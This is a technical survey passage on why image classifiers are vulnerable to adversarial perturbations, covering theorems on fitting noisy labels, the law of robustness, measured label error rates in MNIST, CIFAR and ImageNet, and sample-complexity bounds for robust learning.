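Mistakes can be everywhere while natural error is close to its minimum, because a dense set can be tiny. (The fractions are dense on the number line but take up no length.) One classifier that Belkin and colleagues studied has very small mistaken regions, although its natural error only comes close to the minimum. It divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with a training point at each corner, and it blends the corner labels linearly in between. If one corner has a wrong label, the classifier errs only in the part of the simplex where that corner contributes more than half of the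 blend. In d dimensions this part is 1/2^d of the volume, or less than a millionth when d is 20. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point would get roughly a twentieth of the same simplex wrong.

The theorem doesn't give the amount of data required, so we can't use it to judge whether a real training set is anywhere near large enough for this effect to matter.

### How many samples are enough

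Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, gave the first answer with a number of samples in it. Suppose that k balls of radius ε/2 together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, that each ball has probability at least c₂/k, and that no ball contains both classes. Random noise flips each training label with probability η. If the number of samples m satisfies

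$$m\ge\frac{k}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac{k}{q}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁.

This is a coupon collector argument. Each training sample has probability at least ηc₂/k of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. After m samples, the chance that the ball has no mislabelled point is at most exp(−mηc₂/k), which is at most q/k by the condition on m. By a union bound, the chance that any of the k balls has no mislabelled point is at most q. Points in the same ball are at most ε apart, so one mislabelled point makes every point in its ball vulnerable.

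In the simplest case, two equally common classes are far apart and each fits inside one ball. With 1% label noise, about 740 samples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of 100%. But the attacker here can move an input by the full width of a class, which is far too much to count as a small perturbation.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, doubted that real datasets contain such balls. Their theorem doesn't require the balls to be dense or to contain only one class. It uses the covering number N, the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover a chosen region C. In the L∞ norm, these balls are cubes with sides of length ε. With a budget of ε = 0.1, covering a line of length 1 takes 10 of them, and covering a square with sides of length 1 takes 100.

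If μ(C) is the share of the data that falls in C, the theorem requires

$$m\ge\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{q}$$

and guarantees, again with probability at least 1 − q, that every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4. The proof has four steps:

1. One of the two classes makes up at least half of the data in C. With high probability, at least μ(C)m/4 of the training samples belong to it.
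2. Cover C with N balls and discard every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of this class. There are at most N discarded balls, so together they contain less than half of the class, and the remaining balls contain at least half.
3. Each training sample of this class has a probability of at least η/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. The condition on m makes it very likely that every remaining ball contains at least one such sample.
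4. Every member of the class in a remaining ball is then within ε of a mislabelled point. These members are at least half of a class that is itself at least half of C, which gives the quarter.

Step 2 is the main improvement. The balls don't all have to be dense, because the sparse ones together can't contain much of the data.

Take data spread in any way over the unit square, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, so that N is 100. With 10% noise and 95% confidence, the theorem needs

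$$\frac{8\times100}{0.1}\ln\frac{200}{0.05}\approx 66{,}000$$

samples to guarantee an adversarial error of at least 25%. About 6,600 of them have wrong labels. With 1% noise the theorem needs ten times as many samples but the same number of wrong labels, so what matters is how many wrong labels there are and not what share of the training set they make up. If the 100 balls happened to be equally likely and each contained only one class, the earlier theorem would need just 7,600 samples and would guarantee 100%.

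### Where the guarantee stops

Each extra dimension multiplies the covering number. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that with a budget of 0.2 the theorem would need about 10^784 samples. Their figure is rough, since dividing each side of the 784-dimensional cube into five gives 5^784, or about 10^548, balls. No dataset will come close to either number, yet networks trained on only 50,000 digits become more vulnerable when some of the labels are wrong.

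Real digits occupy only a tiny part of the cube, and the theorem lets us choose C freely, so a better choice of C may need far less data. For example, suppose 20% of the data sits in a small cube with sides of length ε, which one ball covers, and the rest is spread over the full cube. With 10% noise, about 1,500 samples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an adversarial error of at least 5% in any number of dimensions.

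Paleka and Sanyal used earlier results for CIFAR-10 to test whether photographs are concentrated in this way, perhaps on a surface with few dimensions. If the data had k effective dimensions, a fourfold increase in the budget would reduce both N and the noise rate needed for a given adversarial error by a factor of 4^k. In the measurements, that increase reduced the noise rate needed for 80% adversarial error from 70% to 10%, a factor of seven. This makes k about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

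A better proof alone could not close the gap either, because Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which a classifier fits an enormous number of noisy labels and is still robust. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. The classifier gives the true class everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points. An attacker with an L2 budget below 1/4 can therefore succeed only by starting very close to one of those points or to the true boundary.

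In high dimensions, almost no input is close to either. As on the inner of the two concentric spheres, random points are nearly always about √2 apart, and nearly all of them have a first coordinate close to zero. The adversarial error tends to zero as d grows, even with 1.01^d training samples, which is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

No ordinary training method would produce this classifier, which has isolated single-point exceptions. But a theorem about every interpolating classifier must also hold for this one, so any stronger guarantee needs an assumption about the data or about how the classifier learns.

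### Where the wrong labels fall

Both theorems assume that the noise is uniform, meaning that every training label is equally likely to be wrong. An attacker who could choose which labels to corrupt would gain little over uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniform noise guarantees at least half as much adversarial error as the attacker's best choice, provided that the perturbation budget doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor. The attacker would corrupt labels where the data are densest, and uniform noise also corrupts labels there because most of the samples are there.

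Wrong labels do much less harm outside the dense regions. Another of their constructions puts half of the data in A common intervals on a line and the other half in B rare ones, with B much larger than A. A mislabelled point exposes everything within ε on either side. That is 2ε/A of all the data if the point is in a common interval, but only 2ε/B if it is in a rare one. With 10 common and 1,000 rare intervals, a wrong label in a common interval does 100 times as much damage as one in a rare interval.

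With a suitable number of samples, every interpolating classifier then has a substantial adversarial error if the noise is uniform. If the same amount of noise is all in the rare half instead, an interpolating classifier can have an adversarial error of only the order of A/B. We therefore can't judge the harm well from the rate of label noise unless we also know which examples have the wrong labels.

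### How a learner's bias spreads the damage

A learner may also make far more inputs vulnerable than just those near a wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal illustrated this with data on a line segment in a plane, where the true class is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right. For example, the segment could be 100 units long, with an attacker's budget of 0.1 and five points on the left wrongly labeled 1.

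One learner makes an exception only at those five points. Each exposes 0.1 units on either side, so together they expose 1% of the segment. A second learner fits each wrong label with a T-shaped region. The T's infinitely thin stem rises from the mislabelled point to a bar just above the segment, within the attacker's reach. An attacker can push any correctly classified point below the bar straight up into the wrong class. If each bar extends 2 units to either side and the bars don't overlap, the five together expose 20% of the segment.

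Both learners have zero natural error and fit the same labels. The second is worse because it is smooth along a direction in which the data never vary, so a single wrong label affects its predictions far away in that direction. Similarly, the memorising linear classifier for black and white squares fitted each wrong label along directions in which ordinary images have very small components.

To see whether neural networks behave like this, Paleka and Sanyal trained a small one on 50 points in three dimensions. The points varied widely in the first dimension and hardly at all in the third, and label noise flipped 10% of the labels. A shift of 0.04 in the third dimension moved nearly every point into a region that the network assigned to a single class. Within the plane of the data, only small circles around the mislabelled points were vulnerable to shifts of the same size. The pattern appeared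 in all three runs, but a toy dataset and a few plots of decision regions are weak evidence about large networks.

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer need far less data than their theorem requires, with the number of samples growing only as a power of the dimension and the number of neurons. For linear regression, Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, did prove that a specific learner turns harmless overfitting into severe vulnerability. The learner has more weights than samples and picks the smallest weights that fit every label exactly. They measured error as the squared difference from the true function, and let the attacker move the input by an L2 distance of up to ε. If θ̂ is the vector of learned weights, then

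$$\varepsilon^2\|\hat\theta\|^2+\text{natural}\;\le\;\text{adversarial}\;\le\;2\left(\varepsilon^2\|\hat\theta\|^2+\text{natural}\right)$$

where "natural" and "adversarial" are the expected squared errors without and with an attack (both averaged over the noise in the training labels and the possible true weights). Large weights thus hurt under attack even when they do no harm otherwise.

Hao and Zhang worked under conditions in which overfitting is known to be benign, so the natural error goes to zero as the training set grows. They proved that unless the noise is very small, the adversarial error still grows without limit for any fixed perturbation size, even though the true function is robust. Without noise, the learned weights are a projection of the true weights and can't be longer than them, so the fitted model is robust too. The model fits its training data perfectly in both cases,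 so the comparison isolates the effect of the noise.

Under some further conditions, penalising this learner's large weights can't keep both errors small, however strong the penalty. Hao and Zhang extended the main result to very wide two-layer networks, but only when training barely changes the weights and the network behaves almost like a linear model.

### More data can make it worse

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, returned to arbitrary interpolating methods, again for predicting numbers. The true function is smooth, and each training value is the true value plus some noise ξ. They proved that interpolation adds a term to the best achievable adversarial error:

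$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\left(|\xi_i|-t\right)_+^2\,dx$$

Here t is how far the fitted curve may miss each training value, with t = 0 for an exact fit, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. An attacker who starts at x moves to the training point X_i within reach that has the largest noise, where the fitted curve has to be wrong by nearly that amount.

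A larger training set puts more points within the attacker's reach, so the largest noise among them grows. (For normally distributed noise, the square of the largest of k values grows roughly like 2 ln k times the variance.) Peng and Yang call this a curse of sample size. Without an attack, some interpolating methods learn as fast as any method can, so the curse would not appear on an ordinary test set. The curse disappears, up to a constant factor, if the method fits the training values loosely enough.

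This is the opposite of what happened with the quadratic network on concentric spheres, where every label was correct and more data removed the adversarial examples altogether. More data can fix a vulnerability caused by too few samples, but if the same share of the new labels is wrong and the classifier fits them all, the new wrong labels create new points to attack.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting them. They measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of L2 distance between inputs. A low constant guarantees robustness. If a classifier outputs 1 on an image and its answer changes when the output reaches 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz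 constant.

Let n be the number of training samples, d the number of input dimensions, p the number of parameters and σ² the variance of the label noise. Suppose the model's average squared error on the training set is below σ² by some gap g, which it can achieve only by fitting part of the noise. Then, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixel values, the square root takes these values:

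| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per image) | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 6 million | 2.8 |
| 47 million (nd) | 1 |

Classically, about n parameters are enough to fit n labels. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension.

The proof first considers how well one smooth function can fit random labels of +1 and −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input is nearly always close to its average, and more so in higher dimensions. Points spread evenly over a sphere and normally distributed points both have this property. A function that is nearly always close to its average can't often be near both +1 and −1, so the probability that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters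 can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

The law depends on the assumption that the labels contain noise. Without noise, the model could learn the smooth true function, and no lower bound would hold. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law also doesn't apply to a model that stops training once its error reaches the noise level. The law is therefore another result about the harm of fitting wrong labels, and it doesn't show that small models must be fragile if they don't fit those labels.

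The theorem also doesn't show that large models are robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits all the labels with about nd parameters by placing a gentle bump at each training point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Linear models show that the number of parameters alone isn't enough. They have one parameter per input dimension, so p equals d and the formula gives √n no matter how large the model is. This fits with Hao and Zhang's result, where adversarial error explodes even though the model has more weights than samples. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which a type of model built on random features stays non-robust at every size, while certain very wide networks become as smooth as the law allows once p reaches about nd.

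A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't necessarily mean a large adversarial error, because the constant measures only the function's steepest slope, and a function can be extremely steep in a few places that hardly any image is near. Bubeck and Sellke note that an interpolating function can have a tiny average squared slope despite a large Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) bounds a quantity more relevant to attacks, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. The result implies that an interpolating classifier with about as many parameters as samples must be unstable. In the version that Peter summarises, for a finite set of possible classifiers, the average distance is at most of the order of p/(n√d), where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers. To keep that bound from shrinking as the dimension grows, p must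 be about n√d, which is 1.7 million for a dataset the size of MNIST, compared with 47 million for the original law.

The strength of the law's bound depends largely on isoperimetry, which nobody has established for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, but its bounds are much weaker. According to Peter's summary, one grows only like n^(1/d), which is 1.01 for MNIST, and the other like √(n/p), which no longer contains the dimension. Peter's extensions keep the original rate under milder assumptions about the inputs. They cover data that mix several distributions, samples that depend on one another, and models with many outputs, although with K outputs the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant can be weaker by a factor of √K. All of them still require noisy labels.

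Bubeck and Sellke also tried to apply the law to ImageNet, in a discussion they called highly speculative. They guessed that the effective dimension of its photographs is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, and concluded that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Researchers were then training networks with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters for robustness on ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke's estimate treats the hidden constants as close to 1, but Peter's version of the theorem has explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise, and they include a division by 512. For 60,000 MNIST-sized images and one parameter per image, the proven lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then at most 0.055, instead of the 28 it would be if the constants were 1, and this is too low to rule out a smooth fit. The law gives a reason to expect that smooth fits to noisy labels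 need large models, but it can't yet be used to calculate how large a particular network has to be.

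## How much wrong labels matter in real image datasets

The theorems about fitting wrong labels require either enormous training sets or assumptions that nobody has verified for photographs, so experiments are needed to learn how much wrong labels matter in practice. Researchers have added wrong labels to standard datasets and attacked the networks trained on them. They have also counted the wrong labels already in those datasets.

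### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Sanyal and colleagues began with a problem almost as simple as the black and white squares. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training images by copying these digits and adding normally distributed noise to every pixel. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a network with four fully connected layers, and attacked it using PGD with L∞ perturbations of up to 64/255, or about 0.25.

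When the pixel noise was weak, all copies of a digit were nearly identical. The network then couldn't fit the wrong labels, and its natural and adversarial error both stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, it fitted every label, and adversarial error rose faster than natural error. At a pixel noise variance of 1, natural error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates while adversarial error jumped.

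The simplest argument about wrong labels does not explain this result, because it assumes that an attacker can move an image onto a mislabelled training image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a variance of 1 typically makes two copies of the same digit differ by more than 4 at some pixel, far beyond the attacker's budget of 0.25. But when Sanyal and colleagues plotted the activations of the network's last hidden layer, most of the attacked 0s lay close to the training 0s labelled "1". The attacked images thus resembled the memorised ones inside the network even though their pixels were far apart. Similarly, in the linear version of the squares problem, each memorised label changed the classifier's output on every image.

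The timing also suggests that the wrong labels caused the vulnerability. After 20 training steps, the network separated the correctly labelled images well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. The attack produced far fewer adversarial examples at that point than after 160 steps, when the network had fitted all the wrong labels. Stopping training early therefore reduced the vulnerability in this problem.

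Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment on all of MNIST with a convolutional network, giving random labels to a share of the training images. Adversarial error again rose sharply as that share grew, while natural error rose much more slowly. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar. Paleka and Sanyal read the graph as showing that the 80% adversarial error at 10% label noise mentioned earlier occurred with an L∞ perturbation limit of only 0.004, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image file.

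Random wrong labels can do a lot of harm in real networks, even with far fewer samples than the theorems require. Whether they explain the vulnerability of networks trained on the standard datasets depends on how many wrong labels those datasets contain and which images have them.

### Wrong labels in the original datasets

Sanyal and colleagues also found mislabelled images in the original training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In all the examples they show, ordinarily trained networks fitted the wrong label. Networks trained adversarially, or with a variant called TRADES that balances accuracy on natural images against stability under attack, fitted none of these labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they searched by inspecting the robustly trained networks' training errors by hand, which could only reveal wrong labels that those networks had failed to fit.

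The MNIST training set does contain mislabelled digits. *Confident Learning* (2019) also reports blatant errors in it, which the researchers found by a different method. They trained a small network on part of the data, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and looked at the images whose given labels had the lowest predicted probability.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the same method to estimate how common such errors are. Five crowd workers reviewed each image that the method flagged, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. Nobody checked the other images, so most of the estimates are lower bounds.

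| Dataset | Images examined | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | test set | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | test set | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | test set | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | validation set | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | whole dataset | 10.12% (estimated from a sample) |

A more thorough check of ImageNet doubled the estimate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that about 12% of the original labels on the 50,000 validation images are incorrect, after trained annotators relabeled every image with help from several AI models. About 5.5% of all images show a single ImageNet class that differs from the label, and 2.8% show several classes, none of which matches the label. The remaining 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all.

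All of these figures except QuickDraw's come from test or validation images, but a network's robustness depends on the labels it was trained on. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about ImageNet's training set, which differs somewhat from its validation set. If the CIFAR-10 training set has the same error rate as the test set, about 270 of its 50,000 labels are wrong.

### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

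If wrong labels cause vulnerability, a training method that produces robust networks should avoid fitting them. To test this, Sanyal and colleagues randomised the labels of 15% of MNIST's training images. An ordinary network fitted all the labels. A network adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels.

This shows that almost all the labels the network left unfitted were randomised ones, but the network still fitted most of the wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received a random label. Roughly a tenth of those would have got the correct digit by chance, which leaves about 8,100 wrong labels. The network fitted about seven in eight of them.

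Adversarial training may mostly delay the fitting of wrong labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at several noise rates, and test accuracy peaked before the networks fitted the noisy training set. At 80% noise, standard adversarial training did not converge at all. (Robust accuracy also fell late in training when all the labels were the true ones, so wrong labels can't be the only thing that goes wrong there.)

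Not fitting unusual labels can also lower test accuracy, because some unusual labels are correct. Suppose a training set contains a single picture of an odd-looking breed of cat. During training, this picture is hard to distinguish from a dog mislabelled "cat", since nothing else in the training set supports either label. But the test set will contain more cats of the odd breed, and a network that memorises the picture will classify some of them correctly.

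The accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 fits this account. The budgets here are in the L2 norm, and a budget of 0 means ordinary training.

| Training budget | Test accuracy | Training images left unfitted (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | about 10 |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | about 1,400 |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | about 7,000 |

Even with the smaller budget, adversarial training fails to fit roughly five times as many training images as the 270 that are likely to have wrong labels. Most of the images it fails to fit must therefore have correct labels.

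Sanyal and colleagues looked for test images that are misclassified as a result. They found pairs of very similar images, one from the test set and one from the training set. An ordinary network classified both images in each pair correctly, and a robustly trained one got both wrong. The researchers picked these pairs by eye, so the pairs don't show how common the effect is. They also systematically compared the self-influence of training images, which is how much less likely a network is to classify an image correctly when trained without it. Self-influence was higher than average among images that the ordinary network fitted and the adversarially trained one did not. These were images that a network has to memorise because the other training images help little in classifying them.

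Sanyal and colleagues tested networks on a two-dimensional problem in which the data lay in circles of different sizes, each belonging to one of two classes. A network trained in the ordinary way classified every circle correctly, but its boundary passed very close to many of them. A network trained adversarially did not fit the smallest circles, but it left a wide margin around the large ones, which contained most of the data.

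The success of adversarial training doesn't show how much of the original vulnerability came from wrong labels, because the training also changes how the network handles rare images and the shape of its decision boundary. Comparing different types of network doesn't show this either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels corrupted. Some were robust to attack but coped badly with the noisy labels, and others did the reverse.

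### Human mistakes and random mistakes

Most of these experiments used random wrong labels. People make different mistakes, and Paleka and Sanyal tested whether the difference matters. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 whose training images had been relabelled by paid annotators. The new labels disagreed with the original ones on about 9% of CIFAR-10 images and about 40% of CIFAR-100 images. For each dataset, Paleka and Sanyal trained separate ResNet34s (standard 34-layer networks) on the original labels, the human labels, and labels with random mistakes at the same rate as the human ones, until each network fitted every training label. They then attacked all the networks with PGD at a range of L∞ budgets.

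On both datasets, random mistakes made the network more vulnerable than human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted about 4,500 human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that people mostly mislabel atypical images, which have few others near them. They checked this with memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training (much the same idea as self-influence). The images that the annotators mislabelled had higher scores on average than CIFAR-10 images in general.

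Their construction with common and rare intervals, described earlier, shows that wrong labels on atypical data can be nearly harmless. Suppose half of the data lies in 10 common intervals and half in 100,000 rare ones, and each interval is half a unit long. There are 60,000 training points, 10% of their labels are wrong, and the perturbation budget is 0.1.

- If the noise is uniform, about 3,000 wrong labels fall in the common intervals, or 300 in each. Every point there has a wrong label within reach, so any classifier that fits the labels has an adversarial error of at least 50%.
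- If all 6,000 wrong labels are in the rare half, each exposes at most 0.2 units out of 50,000. Together they expose at most 2.4% of the rare half, which is 1.2% of the data.

The rare half has to be extremely spread out for this to work. With 1,000 rare intervals instead of 100,000, each would contain about six wrong labels, which would expose most of the interval. With 100,000, the training set has only about 30,000 points for all the rare intervals combined, so most of them contain no training point. The result therefore applies to mistakes on images that are close to unique in the training set. It also assumes that the classifier makes an exception only at the mislabelled point itself, but the two-image experiment shows that networks can misclassify much more than that point.

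Human mistakes may also be milder because networks can learn some of them without memorising them. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced the human labels, attributes the mistakes to misleading or ambiguous images and describes them as harder to learn from than random mistakes at the same rate. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that networks learn more of the human mistakes than of the random ones without memorising them. For example, in one group of deer pictures, the annotators had often chosen "horse", and horses were also the nearest other class in the network's representation. A network that would already classify such a picture as a horse doesn't need to bend its boundary sharply to fit the label. Unlike Paleka and Sanyal's explanation, this one concerns mistakes that need no memorising, but both could be true of different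 images.

Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern also don't fit the definition of overfitting very well. Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks reproduced ImageNet's wrong test labels more often than small ones did, and were less accurate than small ones on the same images once the labels were corrected. The networks had not trained on those images, so they can't have memorised the labels. They had learned a habit of the people who labelled the dataset, and that habit holds in new data from the same source. The theorems about label noise assume random mistakes, so they don't describe this case.

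### How much of the vulnerability this explains

The human-label experiment gives the best available indication of how much wrong labels matter in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the standard labels are easy to fool, and perhaps 270 of those labels are wrong. The human labels contain about 17 times as many mistakes, yet training on them hardly changed adversarial error. In the linear classifier for black and white squares, the damage grew with the square root of the number of wrong labels, so 17 times as many would have made the classifier about four times easier to fool. If the wrong standard labels were the main cause of the network's vulnerability and did harm in a similar way, the human labels should have made it noticeably easier to fool. Random mistakes at the same rate did raise adversarial error, so the network was not already too vulnerable for further harm to show.

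Wrong labels therefore probably account for only a small part of the vulnerability of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. This inference is uncertain because it relies on one type of network and assumes that the mistakes in the standard labels resemble those of the later annotators. If the 270 mistakes fell on typical images, they could do more harm than expected from their number. Sanyal and colleagues, who argued that label noise is a cause of vulnerability, also wrote that removing it is not enough for robustness. The experiments with concentric spheres and synthetic faces support this, since networks there failed to find a robust classifier even though one existed and no labels were wrong.

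Much less is known about ImageNet and CIFAR-100, where wrong labels are at least ten times as common as in CIFAR-10. No one seems to have published the direct test, which is to correct the training labels, retrain the same network and attack both versions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested something related in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They fine-tuned two modern pretrained networks on noisy datasets, including the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. By the end of training the networks had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels, so pretraining on a large dataset does not stop a network from memorising them. When Li and colleagues removed the examples that their method flagged as mislabelled and retrained, accuracy on unmodified test images rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points over 22 noisy settings. Removing equally many random examples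 changed it by less than two points. Fitting the wrong labels clearly increased error on unmodified images in these settings, though many of them had far more noise than the standard datasets. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the retrained networks would also be harder to attack.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measures a kind of robustness with corrected labels, but it corrects only the test labels and leaves the networks unchanged. It measures effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on a difficult set of images than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. Correcting the labels moved the average for 22 models that match images to text from 3.7 points below the prediction to 2.1 points above it. Wrong test labels can therefore reverse a conclusion about robustness to difficult natural images. This kind of robustness is different from resistance to an attacker,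 and a network can have either one without the other.

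## How too little data and the bias of gradient descent cause vulnerability

Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of why CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool, so most of the vulnerability must have causes that operate even when every label is correct. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known learning method might produce vulnerable classifiers:

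1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient to identify one, but the computation is intractable.
4. A workable method exists, and nobody has found it yet.

They thought the first unlikely for images, given how robust human vision seems to be. The other three concern learning. To help tell them apart, we can imagine the number of samples growing without limit while every label stays correct and the training method stays the same. If the adversarial error falls to the lowest level that any classifier could reach, the cause was a shortage of data, and the original classifier had overfitted. If some error above that level remains, that part is not overfitting, though it may still be a bug.

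### When the computation is the obstacle

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a classification task for which an efficient algorithm can find an accurate linear classifier from a moderate number of samples. A similar number of samples also contains enough information to identify a classifier that withstands large L2 perturbations, but no efficient algorithm in a very broad class can find one that withstands even small perturbations.

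These are statistical query algorithms, which learn from approximate averages rather than individual examples. Each query returns the average of some function over the whole distribution, with a small error. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent are all examples. On the constructed task, the number of queries they need grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the error in each answer is exponentially small. No feasible dataset could provide averages that precise, so more data would not enable these algorithms to solve the task efficiently.

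The robust signal is hard to learn because it lies in a randomly chosen subspace of otherwise normally distributed data. Within that subspace, each class has its own distribution, and the two are well separated. Both match a normal distribution in many of their moments (the mean, the variance and so on), so averages over the data give almost no information about which subspace it is.

This proves that computation can be the obstacle, but nobody has shown that photographs resemble the constructed task. The proof also leaves out methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, which looks at individual examples, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too. The linear classifier that the algorithm finds predicts the label on new data, so an attacker who defeats it is reversing a useful non-robust feature, and the vulnerability isn't really a bug.

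Bubeck and colleagues also argued that a lack of data is usually not the obstacle. Suppose a learner has a list of N candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust, and picks any candidate that no attack can fool on the training set. A candidate with an adversarial error above 1% passes this test on m training examples with a probability below 0.99^m, so the chance that any such candidate passes is below N × 0.99^m. For a list of 2^3,072 candidates, one for every way of giving a sign to each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 photograph, about 212,000 examples bring this chance below 1%, which is about four times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Checking 2^3,072 candidates is impossible, however, so learning can be computationally intractable even when it needs only a modest amount of data.

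### Why robust learning can need more samples

There are still problems where robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found one that is simple enough to work through by hand. Let θ be an unknown pattern that gives each of d pixel values either +1 or −1. An image of class y, where y is +1 or −1, is yθ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. The learner multiplies each training image by its label and takes the average:

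$$w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i=\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,g$$

Here n is the number of training images and g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x.

With d = 3,072 and σ = 4, a classifier trained on a single image gives new images of class +1 an average score w·x of about 3,072. The standard deviation of the score is σ‖w‖, or about 914, so the average is more than three standard deviations above zero and the classifier misclassifies fewer than one image in 1,000.

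As with the linear classifier for black and white squares, an attacker who can shift every pixel by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights were exactly θ, this sum would be 3,072 and the attacker would need an ε of about 1 to cancel the average score. But the learned weights contain noise with a standard deviation of 4, which raises the average absolute weight from 1 to 3.29. An ε of 0.30 then cancels the average score, and at ε = 0.5 the adversarial error is about 98%. With 2, 4 and 8 training images, this error falls to roughly 82%, 26% and 1%.

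Here, though, every label is correct, and the errors in the weights come only from chance patterns in a small sample. This is ordinary overfitting, and more clean data fixes it.

The gap between one image and eight is small, but it widens with the dimension d. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow like the fourth root of d, which keeps the problem just easy enough to learn from one image. With 10,000 times as many pixel values, σ is 40, and a single image still gives a natural error below 0.1%, but getting the adversarial error at ε = 0.5 down to 1% takes about 340 images. This is because shrinking the noise in the weights to about the size of the signal takes a number of images proportional to σ², which grows like √d.

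Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better than the averaging one. They considered a version in which the entries of the pattern θ are themselves normally distributed, so that n training images give a best estimate z̄ of θ. An attacker who knows the training images subtracts z̄ from every image of class +1 and adds it to every image of class −1. Given only the training images, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack stays within the allowed size as long as no entry of z̄ exceeds ε in absolute value, and the entries are small when the training images are few and noisy. Robust learning therefore needs at least about ε²√d/ln d samples, up to a constant, while the averaging learner needs at most about ε²√d.

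This lower bound is loose at realistic sizes. For d = 3,072 and σ = 4, it doesn't rule out robust learning from one image. In the example with 10,000 times as many pixel values, it guarantees an adversarial error of at least 47% for any method with only 11 images. Bubeck and colleagues also pointed out that a gap of √d is not enormous, and that their list argument would solve this problem with a number of samples proportional to d.

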